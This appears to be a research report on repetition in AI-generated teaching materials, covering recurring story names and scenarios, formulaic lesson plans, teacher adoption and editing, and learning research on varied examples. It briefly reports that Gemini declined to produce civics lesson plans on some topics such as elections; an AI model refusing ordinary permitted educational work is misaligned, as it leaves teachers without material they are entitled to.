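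In *The Silent Curriculum*, Priyanshu and Vijay (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, models from different companies, for short children's stories about a child who goes on to succeed in a particular occupation. They asked for a unique name and warned against generic ones, but both models mainly called the child Sophie or Lily, whatever the occupation. The names varied much more when the researchers specified a boy. They report no exact counts, and both models are now several generations old.

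The largest counts come from stories that were not written for teaching. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI simple requests such as "Tell me a story", and collected 20,000 answers. At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. These were the most common:

| Word | Share of stories |
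|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% |
| keeper | 48.1% |
| Elias | 26.5% |
| Mara | 16.7% |
| Elara | 13.1% |

Two stories drawn at random from the whole collection would both contain a lighthouse about 26% of the time. The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of recent English-language novels. It was also rare in the training data of the Allen Institute's model, where only 3.8% of the stories used in post-training contained any of the 11 words. A scenario can therefore dominate a model's stories even if it was uncommon in the training data.

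A teacher would rarely ask for a story without giving any details. Hamilton and Mimno mention similar behaviour with more complex requests, but their counts cover only the simple ones. A request for a passage about volcanoes for nine-year-olds is less likely to produce a lighthouse, but the model still has to name the child who visits the volcano.

Names recur even when the requests differ more. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories in four languages from written prompts and pictures. With ordinary prompting, two characters drawn from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, as often as if the model had chosen evenly among about 14 names. If a teacher collected ten such stories from one model, each with one named character, about three of the 45 possible pairs of characters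 would share a name.

A repeated character matters little in a mathematics problem, but more in a reading passage, where the character's job and home may determine the plot and much of the vocabulary. Nobody appears to have counted the scenarios in generated exercises on the scale of Hamilton and Mimno's count, so it is unknown whether bags of coloured balls are as common in probability problems as lighthouses are in stories.

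### Lesson plans with the same structure

Lesson plans can also resemble one another in how they order their tasks. Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, examined this in plans for eighth-grade civics in Massachusetts. They first asked ten local history teachers how they would request a lesson plan. Most gave a short, general request, so the researchers used similar ones. In August 2024 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for an ordinary plan and a "highly interactive" plan on each of the curriculum's 53 standards. Gemini declined some topics, including elections, and the final set had 310 plans with 2,230 activities.

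The researchers classified each activity by Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used scale of thinking skills. The lower three levels are remembering, understanding and applying, and the higher three are analysing, evaluating and creating. About 90% of the activities were at the lower levels, and remembering alone accounted for 45%. These figures probably understate the share of lower-level activities, because the researchers assigned an activity with several options the level of its most demanding one.

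Although the activities tend to call for a low level of thinking, they are spread fairly widely over the scale. The published counts give an effective number of 3.9 levels out of six, partly because one plan usually includes a presentation, a discussion and some kind of exercise. The repetition is clearer when plans are compared with each other. Plans from all three chatbots typically began with an introduction, continued with about four activities, and ended with a reflection and an assessment. The sequence was much the same for the branches of government as for political protest.

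Some activities also recurred. Fifteen of Gemini's 98 plans included a task in which pupils create a hypothetical scenario and analyse the lesson's topic. This task made up about a quarter of Gemini's activities at the creating level, the more ambitious part of its output.

Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson changed less than a teacher might expect. In Gemini's plans, the share of remembering activities fell from 61% to 43%, but understanding and applying activities replaced them, and the share of creating activities fell slightly, from 9% to 8%. Gemini's suggestions for homework and extension work were much more demanding, with 85% at the higher levels, compared with 9% of class activities. Class activities still supplied slightly more than half of all the higher-level tasks because there were so many more of them. The difference may be exaggerated, since extension sections often listed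 several options and the researchers counted only the highest-level one. Even so, a teacher who skipped the extension work would lose many of the plan's most demanding tasks.

Only 6% of the activities included specific multicultural content, such as the experiences of a marginalised group. Nearly all of those activities added an example to the usual account without asking pupils to consider events from that group's point of view.

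These results don't show that people's plans are more varied than the chatbots', because Trust and colleagues had no human-written plans for the same standards. They compare their results with earlier research on Teachers Pay Teachers, an online marketplace for lesson materials, which found many of the same weaknesses. *Hype, Help, or Harm?*, a conference summary of the research, warns of "homogenized" learning experiences, but showing a fall in variety would require a comparison with what teachers used before. The chatbots have also changed since 2024. Copilot ran on a model from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so the three tools amount to only two independent sources.

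Specialised products for teachers showed similar patterns. In *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues generated 30 lesson plans each with GPT-4 and two commercial services, MagicSchool and SchoolAI, which each have over a million users. Each tool wrote five plans on each of six topics, two each in eighth-grade mathematics, science and history.

In the plans from all three tools, the teacher controlled most of the lesson. Lessons typically opened with a real-world scenario, continued with the teacher's explanation and examples, and closed with a summary. The most common kind of classroom talk was repetition of key facts. Pupils often worked in groups, but seldom set their own goals or developed an idea through sustained dialogue. The article gives no counts for these patterns, has no human-written plans for comparison, and doesn't name the models the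 commercial services used. If those services ran on GPT-4 or a closely related model, the similarity between the tools' plans would be weak evidence of similarity across models.

Describing the school differently doesn't seem to change the basic teaching approach in generated lesson plans. In *ChatGPT's pedagogical approach and the potential for hidden curriculum*, Rubel and Goidel analysed 45 plans by ChatGPT-4 for eighth-grade lessons on probability. Some requests described a successful school, some described a struggling one, and some didn't describe the school. In all three cases, the model favoured direct instruction, in which the teacher explains a method and pupils then practise it. Direct instruction can be a good way to teach probability, so this is concerning only if a class rarely learns in any other way.

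### Good ratings for individual plans and problems

In *Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans?*, Kessner and Kaka asked ten teacher educators to rate six high-school plans without telling them who had written each one. Trainee teachers had written three during their teaching practice, and ChatGPT had written the other three for the same topics and standards. ChatGPT's plans scored higher on most criteria, especially structure, clarity and the match between objectives and assessment. The trainees' plans more often had historical nuance, richer inquiry and signs that the writer had particular pupils in mind.

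This is compatible with the evidence of sameness, because the raters judged each plan's quality, not its similarity to other plans. The regular structure that Trust and colleagues call formulaic may even be one reason for the high scores. Three plans on three different topics are also too few to reveal repetition. The comparison was with trainees, who are still learning to plan, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT would do against experienced teachers.

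*EDUMATH* (Christ, Molitz and colleagues, 2025) tested word problems that models had adapted to pupils' interests. Pupils did about as well on these as on problems written by people, and consistently preferred the adapted ones. The pupils' interests gave the models a basis for varying the problems, which a general request for a practice problem does not provide.

Generated texts can score higher than human-written ones on measures of variety within a single text. *COGENT* (2025) reports that generated reading passages for the early grades contained more different words than human-written ones, up to 26% more in second grade. This may simply make a passage harder for a beginner.

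In Tan and colleagues' quality checks, almost all of GPT-5.2's problems were clear, solvable and relevant to the unit, and its essay comments passed every check. Only 85% of the curriculum's problems counted as relevant, and about 88% of the teachers' comments counted as accurate. The checks were biased against some of the human material, but a teacher reviewing the items one by one would still have little reason to reject GPT-5.2's work.

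## How single requests add up to repeated material across classrooms

A teacher who asks a chatbot for a probability problem can't tell from one good answer how many colleagues have received a similar problem. Only someone who reads many of these answers, or a pupil who is given several of them, can notice the repetition.

People who read many generated lessons do notice repetition. *Shiksha Copilot* (Varuvel Dennison et al., 2025) studied an AI lesson planner used in 757 public schools in Karnataka, India. A team of 23 curators, mostly working or trainee teachers, checked the plans before 1,043 other teachers could use them. Some curators saw the repeated treasure hunts and matching exercises as a limitation. These activities recurred mainly because the designers had asked for ones that need little equipment. The teachers generally didn't mind, since they felt able to adapt the activities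 themselves. They had also seen far fewer plans. Most of them made all their plans in one day, 2.6 on average, while the curators checked about 43 each.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) analyses a similar problem in hiring. Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, one applicant in eight gets no interview anywhere, but if all three use the same screening software, half get none. Each employer rejects half of its applicants in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference from its own records.

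### How many teachers use AI

The share of American teachers who use AI at work, even "a little", rose from 34% in 2023 to 61% in 2025, according to surveys reported in *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026). *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* (Kaufman, Woo and colleagues) cites a different survey, from autumn 2023, which found nearly one in five using AI for teaching. In November, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported that use had held steady over the past year. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) puts use at 59% of educators.

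Gallup surveyed 2,232 American teachers in spring 2025 and found that 37% used AI at least monthly to prepare lessons and 33% used it that often to make worksheets or activities.

Far more teachers in England have used AI for schoolwork than use it to plan a given lesson. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* describes surveys of roughly 8,000 to 10,000 teachers in late 2025. Only 12% had never used AI for schoolwork, and among those who had, 54% used it to plan lessons and 50% to write quizzes. But only 14% of teachers had used it to plan their most recent lesson, and 1% had relied on it completely.

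Teachers who are given an AI planning tool may not keep using it. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, commissioned a randomised trial of Aila, an AI lesson planner, with 464 primary teachers. Those encouraged to use Aila spent 49 minutes less on preparation each week, a reduction of about a quarter. But use declined over the ten weeks, as it had in an earlier trial of ChatGPT, and some teachers preferred to adapt plans they already had.

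Teachers who rely on these tools may send them very similar requests. In *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*, Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues analysed records from the 87,000 heaviest American users of one large platform. Only about 18% of these users' conversations were with its general chatbot. Most of the other tools use a form, and those for teaching materials nearly always ask for the grade. Two teachers who enter the same grade and topic would give the model almost the same request, without the incidental details that might have led it to a different scenario.

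### How much teachers change

Teachers could restore some variety by editing, but many pass on generated material unchanged. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, examined 1,349 AI drafts of feedback on students' short answers, mostly in chemistry and computer science. The 117 teachers passed on 78% of the drafts without edits. About half of the teachers never edited a draft, while the tenth who edited most revised about two-thirds or more of theirs.

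The edits may have reduced variety in one respect. When teachers edited a draft, they shortened it from 48 words to 41 on average, and they often replaced an explanation with a brief correction. Models already write too many corrections when they comment on essays.

The researchers removed exact duplicates before sorting the messages by type, which left 834 of the 1,349. Some duplication is harmless, because many pupils give the same right answer and need the same reply. The data also came partly from controlled studies, where several teachers may have marked the same work.

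Other records also suggest that teachers edit generated material lightly. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), most of the secondary teachers surveyed said they had made minor changes to AI-generated marking guides, and none reported major ones. In Karnataka, teachers edited 85 of the 5,542 plans they created on the platform.

Such logs can miss changes that teachers make elsewhere. Varuvel Dennison et al. interviewed 22 of the Karnataka teachers and found that many adapted the plans in their heads, drawing on experience, training materials and colleagues' suggestions. One explained that teachers submit a one-page plan for the record but teach much more than it contains. Pupils read feedback directly, however, so an unedited draft reaches them exactly as the model wrote it.

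Teachers may also change the material by asking again. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (Esbenshade, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,891 teachers who used the Colleague AI platform in 12 Washington State school districts. The teachers averaged 12 conversations and 143 messages in four months, or about 12 messages per conversation. If that count includes the AI's replies, they made an average of about six requests per conversation. A minority of frequent users raised these averages considerably, and they were also more likely to follow up on an answer. The logs don't show whether later answers were more varied than the first.

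### The chance of meeting the same scenario twice

The following calculation is illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured how often particular scenarios recur in generated exercises. Suppose a pupil meets six exercises, each from a separate request, perhaps by a class teacher, a tutor and a cover teacher. If each exercise has a probability p of using a bag of balls, the chance of meeting the bag at least twice is

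P = 1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵

The formula subtracts the chance of no bags and the chance of exactly one.

| Where the six exercises come from | Chance of at least two bags |
|---|---|
| A tool that uses the bag 30% of the time | 58% |
| A tool that uses the bag 5% of the time | 3% |
| Three from each tool | 28% |

The last row may overstate the benefit of a second tool, because that tool probably has its own most common scenario. Suppose the first tool uses a bag 30% of the time and a spinner 5%, and the second does the reverse. If all six exercises come from the first tool, the pupil has a 60% chance of seeing either the bag or the spinner at least twice. If three come from each tool, the chance is still 50%. The chance of seeing either scenario three or more times falls further, from 26% to 11%. If both tools use the bag most often, which is plausible given how much models' outputs overlap,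 switching between them doesn't help.

These figures assume that the requests are independent, which isn't the case when a teacher generates all six exercises in one chat, because the teacher can see the earlier exercises and the model's input includes them. The figures also apply only to topics that suit a bag-of-balls exercise, which are a minority of the topics in a year of mathematics.

The calculation also assumes that every exercise comes from AI. Suppose instead that AI supplied 14% of them, borrowing the English figure for the most recent lesson, and that the rest used the bag 5% of the time. The average probability would be 0.14 × 0.3 + 0.86 × 0.05, or 0.085, and the chance of at least two bags would be about 9%, nearly three times the 3% without AI. A pupil whose teachers all relied on AI would still have a 58% chance.

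### Better single texts and narrower sets

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment in which ideas from a language model improved individual short stories but made the stories more similar to each other. Less creative writers benefited most. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) derives the same tension mathematically. In its model, writers who adopt a common style gain clarity but ignore the value of their distinctiveness to others, so they may conform more than is best for everyone. Similarly, a teacher who saves 49 minutes a week loses nothing if the class next door gets the same worksheet.

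Later work has mostly found the same loss. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays. It also cites an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which ideas developed with ChatGPT clustered together. The most extreme result comes from a reanalysis of a toy-invention experiment, described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Only 6% of the ideas from the ChatGPT group were unique, compared with 100% of those from people without it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* cites follow-up research finding that the sameness can persist after people stop using AI.

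But sharing a model doesn't always have this effect. When Bommasani and colleagues tested automated decisions, systems trained on the same data reliably tended to fail the same people. Systems built on the same underlying model gave mixed results, depending on how developers had adapted the model to each task. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity* reports that in creative work, finer-grained interaction between people and AI, together with more varied AI agents, helps preserve diversity.

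AI can also widen what an individual teacher considers. Esbenshade and colleagues found that Colleague AI's replies regularly added teaching topics missing from the teachers' requests, such as feedback and ways to adapt a lesson for different pupils. But if every teacher received the same additions, their conversations would become more alike.

None of the experiments on writing and ideas had teachers produce exercises. Their results make it likely that exercises would vary less across schools where teachers accept a model's output, but they don't show how much less.

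### Textbooks already repeat examples

Classes shared material long before AI. Every class that uses a particular textbook gets the same bag-of-balls problem, and a national curriculum can extend this to a whole country. AI might even increase variety across classrooms by comparison. If 30% of teachers who ask a chatbot for a problem get a bag of balls, the other 70% get something else.

This objection holds for differences between classes, but it has little bearing on the variety that one pupil meets. Tan and colleagues found human-written problems more varied than any model's. Those human-written problems all came from a single shared curriculum, whose writers could see what each unit already contained. When six teachers make separate requests, nobody can see all the material their pupils will get.

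Karnataka's lesson plans fall between the two, because a model wrote them but curators reviewed them for everyone.

| | Shared textbook | Separate AI requests | Karnataka's shared plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examples | Authors and editors | The model, then each teacher | The model, then curators |
| Who reviews them | Editors, once for all classes | Each teacher, one item at a time | Curators, before release |
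| Order across a course | Authors plan it | Each teacher has to supply it | Plans follow the curriculum, but activities recur |
| Do teachers know others have the same material? | Yes | Usually not | Yes |

The last row matters in practice because a teacher who takes over a class can open last year's textbook to see which examples the pupils know, but has no such record of a colleague's private chats. Schools seldom coordinate the use of AI in other ways either. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Malek Ash and Senseman, reports that in early 2026 only 18% of American teachers had formal guidance from administrators on how to use AI, and 34% had none at all.

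Deliberately chosen material isn't always good, and a dull example in a popular textbook reaches far more pupils than one from a chatbot. Some schools also have no coherent course for AI to displace. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) quotes a Californian teacher who turned to AI because their new school lacked a clear curriculum. Teachers also used material written by others before AI. Authorities in Karnataka had long required handwritten lesson plans because ready-made ones circulated online and in teachers' groups. Whether a pupil's work becomes more repetitive therefore depends on which of these sources AI replaces.

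### Two predictions about the longer term

Repetition could reinforce itself through published material. If teachers post generated worksheets about bags of balls online or sell them on Teachers Pay Teachers, and developers train new models on them, those models may suggest bags of balls more often. Each step is plausible, but nobody appears to have traced generated worksheets into the exercises a later model writes. How often something appears in training text also only partly explains how often models produce it.

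Such a loop would not necessarily make teachers more alike. In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, each writer ends up with a mixture of a personal preference and the AI's habit:

final share = (1 − λ) × preferred share + λ × AI's share

Here λ is the pressure to conform. The model describes writing style, but the same arithmetic applies to problem scenarios. Suppose one teacher would use a bag in 60% of problems and another in 20%, the AI uses it in 90%, and λ is 0.5. The teachers end up at 75% and 55%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. If the developer keeps retraining the AI on what these two teachers write, its share settles at 40%, the average of their preferences, and the teachers end up at 50% and 30%. Retraining changes how often both teachers use the bag, but the gap between them stays at 20 points.

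That result depends on the AI reproducing its training text faithfully, which finished chat models don't do. It also depends on teachers' preferences staying fixed, and Tan and colleagues predict that they will change. They argue that as generated material spreads, people will increasingly see teaching as the routines that are easiest to automate. Teachers would get less practice in the judgement that more ambitious lessons require, and the profession would come to consist of work that technology can reproduce.

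This is an argument about the future, not a finding from their measurements of problems and comments. The worry is also older than chatbots. They cite a 1990 article by Michael Apple and Susan Jungck titled "You don't have to be a teacher to teach this unit".

Teachers' current use of AI gives the prediction only limited support. Few English teachers plan a whole lesson with AI, and fewer than one in five in the Aila trial felt the tool had meaningfully influenced their teaching and planning. The risk may be greater for new teachers. They were more likely than others to save time with Aila, and in Karnataka they tended to follow written plans more closely than experienced colleagues did. If reliance on AI does weaken teachers' judgement, new teachers would probably be affected first, because they have had the least time to develop that judgement.

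## What repeated examples do to pupils' learning

Researchers do not seem to have compared what pupils learn from repetitive AI-generated exercises with what other pupils learn from varied ones. The evidence on whether repetition matters comes mostly from older research on examples, much of it with adults, and from a few recent trials of AI in education that measured other things.

### How variation makes a feature noticeable

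Variation theory, developed by the Swedish education researcher Ference Marton, starts from the claim that people notice a feature when it varies while the rest stays the same. A pupil who has only drawn balls from bags of ten has no reason to think about the total number of balls. If one problem has three red balls in a bag of ten and the next has three in a bag of twenty, only the total changes, and the pupil can see that it matters because the probability of drawing red falls from 3/10 to 3/20.

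Marton calls this step contrast. In the next step, generalisation, the teacher keeps the mathematical idea fixed and changes everything else. Three red balls among ten, three winning tickets among ten and three broken pencils among ten all give 3/10, so pupils can see that the objects don't matter. In a final step, fusion, several features change at once, as they usually do outside school.

A course that only used the bag of balls could include plenty of contrast but no generalisation. Some features would also never change, such as each ball being equally likely to come out. The rule "count the red ones and divide by the total" depends on this, so pupils could learn the rule perfectly and never find out that it has a condition.

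Another bag of balls would not expose the gap. Suppose that pupils have practised on bags with 3 red and 2 blue balls, and that they now count the possibilities and divide in four new problems:

| New problem | Answer from counting and dividing | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A box holds 3 red and 2 blue pens. What is the probability of taking out a red one? | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Half of a spinner is red, a quarter is blue and a quarter is green. What is the probability of red? | 1/3 | 1/2 |
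| A drawing pin landed point up in 60 of 100 throws. Estimate the probability that it lands point up. | 1/2 | About 3/5 |
| A bag holds 3 red and 2 blue balls. Maya takes out a red one and keeps it. What is the probability that the next one is red? | 3/5 | 1/2 |

A pupil who can't solve the pens problem has tied the method to the story. A pupil who solves it but answers 1/3 for the spinner has learned the arithmetic without learning when it applies. A fine labelling scheme would count pens in a box as a new scenario, but the pens problem doesn't reveal this second gap. The last question keeps the same scenario and reveals another assumption, that the contents of the bag never change. These wrong answers are predictions from the theory, not results from a class.

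### Learning a method from two stories

Psychologists have used a puzzle about a tumour to study transfer, the ability to carry a method from one setting to another. A doctor has rays that could destroy the tumour, but at full strength they would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) describes experiments in which people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once, and then tried to solve a puzzle with a similar solution. *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) summarises the typical results of such experiments. About 10% of people solve the puzzle without any story, about 30% solve it after reading about the general,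 and about 75% solve it once the researchers tell them to use the story. Many people could therefore apply the method but did not notice that it was relevant. Pupils get a similar hint from a worksheet headed "Probability" but not from a mixed exam paper.

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983), some people read a second story, about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water at the same time. After describing how the two stories were alike, they solved the tumour puzzle more often than people who had read only one relevant story. Those who described the shared idea better were more likely to succeed.

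The same experiments tested whether an explanation could replace the second story. Stating the principle or showing a diagram of it helped people little if they had read one story, but a great deal if they had read two. If this also holds in mathematics, a clear explanation of the probability rule may not help pupils much when the teacher illustrates it only with a bag of balls.

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated the effect of the second story from that of comparing the two stories. They divided 77 students into four groups and gave them the tumour puzzle immediately after the stories. The last column includes students who found the solution only after a hint.

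| Stories | Compared them? | Solved without a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with the same solution | Yes | 47% | 68% |
| Two with the same solution | No | 16% | 74% |
| One, plus an unrelated story | Yes | 16% | 53% |
| One, plus an unrelated story | No | 25% | 30% |

Two stories without a comparison did not help students notice the method for themselves, but they did help once students had a hint. The groups had only 19 or 20 students each, so the difference between 47% and 16% is nine students versus three. Still, the result suggests that a worksheet with problems about a bag, a spinner and a late bus may not help pupils much unless someone asks them what the problems have in common. Models are unlikely to add that question unprompted, since about four-fifths of the problems they write require a computation.

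Even the benefit of comparison was fragile. In a second experiment, 97 students filled in an unrelated questionnaire after the stories, and some did not try the puzzle until a week later. Without a hint, 6% to 11% of each group solved it, about the same as people who had never read a story. Catrambone and Holyoak later produced the benefit even with a week's delay, but only by using three stories instead of two, asking detailed questions about the shared idea, and rewording the puzzle to emphasise that idea.

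### Similar examples can help memory

Similarity between examples also has a benefit. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 psychology students whose textbook explained the tumour puzzle. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students were asked how to mend the filament inside a sealed lightbulb with a laser, without breaking the glass. The solution is again to use several weak beams, and 17 of the 21 found it, compared with one of the ten students whose textbooks did not cover the tumour puzzle.

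These students had only one earlier example, a delay of several days and no hint. They most likely succeeded because a laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is. In a second experiment, both superficial resemblance and shared structure affected whether people thought of the earlier story. Shared structure mattered more for whether they could use the story after the researchers pointed it out.

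Pupils who practise with bags of balls should therefore find it easier to remember the method when another bag appears in an exam, but their marks would overstate how well they could handle a question about a weather forecast. If a test repeats an exercise exactly, pupils may recognise the question and recall the answer instead of working it out, though this is an inference, not a finding about AI-generated tests.

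Most of this research used one puzzle with one clever solution, while pupils practise a mathematical method over days or weeks. Fred Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer came closer to this in a 1994 experiment on geometry for programming machine tools. Some students studied worked examples, which are problems with the full solution written out, and others first tried to solve the problems themselves. The students who studied worked examples gained the most from variety. They also did better on new problems and reported less mental effort, so variety may be easier to handle when pupils don't have to find the solution at the same time.

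### Why variety can slow pupils down

Research in other fields shows a similar trade-off between early progress and later flexibility. In *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) conclude from their review that more variable examples tend to make learning harder at first but eventually lead to more general and robust performance. They add that researchers in different fields have repeatedly rediscovered this principle and given it new names. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The role of variability* gives the example of tennis players, who improve more slowly at first if they practise serves from different places but will probably serve better in the end.

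A Newswise caption credited to Raviv gives much the same reason as Marton: variety helps people see which features are relevant and which are not.

In two laboratory studies, varied practice helped people apply what they had learned to new material. In *The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars*, people learned to recognise two sets of everyday objects, one from a single image of each object and the other from four. They were later better at recognising new images of the objects they had seen in four versions. *Enhancing task-demands disrupts learning but enhances transfer gains in short-term task-switching training* reports that people who practised with changing rules and materials improved less during practice than people whose materials stayed the same, but gained more on new tasks. A teacher who judged the two kinds of practice by marks on the day's worksheet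 would therefore choose the one that helps pupils less with new tasks.

However, not every kind of variety helps. *Training principles to advance expertise* describes experiments in which people used computer mice with reversed movements. Practising with several mice, each faulty in a different way, did not help them use a new faulty mouse, but moving one faulty mouse to many targets did help them reach new targets. *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* reports that varying the phase of a striped pattern helped people generalize what they had learned, while varying its contrast did not, although neither property was relevant to the task. Gorman found that varied practice had both positive and negative effects in a throwing task.

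None of these experiments involved school mathematics, so they don't show how many scenarios a teacher should use for probability. Their results suggest that the number of scenarios is a poor guide by itself, because the effect on learning depends on what changes between examples.

A familiar scenario also makes learning easier for a beginner. Cognitive load theory, as described in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), divides the mental effort of learning into three parts. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, extraneous load from the way a teacher or text presents it, and germane load from fitting new knowledge into long-term memory. A problem about a football tournament draw adds extraneous load for a pupil who doesn't know how such draws work. If the problem uses the familiar bag of balls instead, the pupil can spend that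 effort on the mathematics.

Marton's contrast step also needs this kind of repetition. To show that the total matters, a teacher should change it while keeping the bag, the colours and the number of red balls the same. Separate requests to a chatbot are unlikely to produce such a sequence. The first problem in this report had a bag with 5, 7 and 3 balls of the three colours, and the second had 4, 6 and 2. The pupil gets a monotonous repeat of the scenario, but all three counts change, so no single feature stands out for comparison.

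The harm from repeated examples depends on what is repeated and when. In a first lesson on probability, it is probably sensible for every problem to involve drawing from a bag, but using only those problems in revision six weeks later leaves pupils unprepared for problems that look different. Repeating one type of task for too long may be more harmful than repeating a scenario. A class that only computes probabilities gets no practice in explaining when a rule applies, even if every problem has a different scenario.

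### A trial of AI-assisted teaching in Turkey

Sungu, Lira and Duckworth tested in a randomised trial how giving teachers an AI tool affects their pupils. They released a draft of their results, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, in June 2026. The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 in a chain of private middle and high schools, according to Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*.

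*The Classroom AI Reality Check* reports that the researchers randomly assigned whole subject departments, 85 in 14 schools, because teachers in the same department often share materials. One group taught as usual, one received a version of ChatGPT with access to the official Turkish curriculum, and one received the same tool along with emails encouraging its use. Teachers with the tool also had an hour of training.

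The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils. Edutopia's *Using AI for Lesson Planning* reports more than 500 teachers and about 14,000 pupils, which may be everyone the researchers originally assigned. The pupil figure may instead count each pupil once per course, since Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* reports more than 14,000 combinations of pupil and course.

Pupils rated how enjoyable, interesting and important they found each course. Motivation, as measured by these ratings, was 0.11 standard deviations lower where teachers had the tool, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The drop was larger where teachers had used AI heavily before the trial. Average results on external exams did not change.

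The effect differed between teachers. The researchers classed teachers as lower-performing if their pupils had done worse before the trial than their department colleagues' pupils. Access to the tool lowered achievement among these teachers' pupils by 0.13 standard deviations and confidence by 0.18. Kirschner notes that pupils of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and perhaps a small benefit.

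Several features of the trial make its results less certain. The researchers did not measure motivation at the start, so they relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable. Many exam scores were near the maximum, which would hide some differences in achievement. Teachers without the tool could use other AI, so the trial compared one tool with whatever teachers chose for themselves.

The trial does not separate the effect of sameness from the effects of other features of AI-assisted lessons. Barshay reports that the researchers neither observed classrooms nor analysed the generated materials, so they don't know whether the materials were repetitive. Sungu speculated that repetition might be one reason pupils were less motivated, telling Barshay, "If everything is very uniform, it just becomes a bit more boring." Sungu also suspects that weaker teachers were more likely to use the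 output unchanged.

Records of how teachers used the tool are consistent with that suspicion. Two-thirds of their conversations produced materials such as homework, tests and syllabuses, and only 16% were about matters like misconceptions or adapting work for different pupils. The median conversation contained two requests. Teachers could still have edited the materials outside the tool.

Kirschner's explanation concerns lesson preparation rather than the sameness of the exercises. When teachers prepare a lesson, they choose examples, anticipate mistakes and judge what the class already knows. A teacher who skips this work may teach less well, even from an excellent and unusual worksheet. If Kirschner is right, making the generated exercises more varied would do little for these pupils. To separate the effect of sameness from that of skipped preparation, a trial would have to give all teachers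 generated exercises of similar quality, vary the scenarios for only half the teachers, and later test the pupils on problems with unfamiliar scenarios.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students over three semesters, in which the researchers encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own courses. Students did better in supervised, in-person exams, with no change in engagement or satisfaction, so AI in teaching doesn't always reduce motivation or leave average results unchanged. The two trials are hard to compare, because these were university students and the tools differed from course to course. Designing a tool for a particular course requires instructors to think about its students, which fits Kirschner's explanation. It would also tend to make materials differ between courses, so this trial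 can't isolate the effect of variety either.

### Problems based on pupils' interests

Generated exercises can also draw on what pupils like. Christ and colleagues tested this at two American primary schools with EDUMATH 30B, which generates word problems and filters out those it predicts are unsuitable. Each worksheet had one generated problem and one written by a person, and teachers screened all of them beforehand.

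At the first school, 82 fourth-graders completed one worksheet a week for four weeks. Teachers picked a topic they thought the pupils would like, and every pupil received the same problems. At the second school, 12 pupils getting extra help with mathematics received generated problems on topics they had named in a survey. They completed 19 worksheets between them.

| | Solved the human-written problem | Solved the generated problem | Preferred the generated problem |
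|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic for everyone | 68.2% | 70.6% | 64.0% |
| Topic chosen for each pupil | 73.7% | 68.4% | 94.7% |

The differences in the share of problems solved were not statistically significant, and at the second school the difference was a single worksheet. Pupils' preference for the generated problems was clearer, and the reason they gave most often was that they liked the topic.

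The generated problems may have differed little from the human-written ones except in topic. On one worksheet, the human-written problem has two boys collecting 25 and 20 milk bottles for recycling, and the generated one has Superman finding 15 and 25 bones for the dog Krypto. Both require adding the two numbers. The recycling problem also has a longer introduction, which may have put some pupils off. The human-written problems did not use the chosen topics, so the preference for the generated ones is evidence for matching topics to pupils, whoever writes the problem.

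The study did not test what pupils could do later, so it can't show whether the new scenarios improved transfer. A problem about Superman's dog bones makes addition more appealing, but a pupil who can solve it hasn't necessarily learned when to add. Research on comparing stories suggests that pupils could learn this by looking at the two problems side by side and identifying what they share. The worksheet only had pupils choose the problem they liked best.

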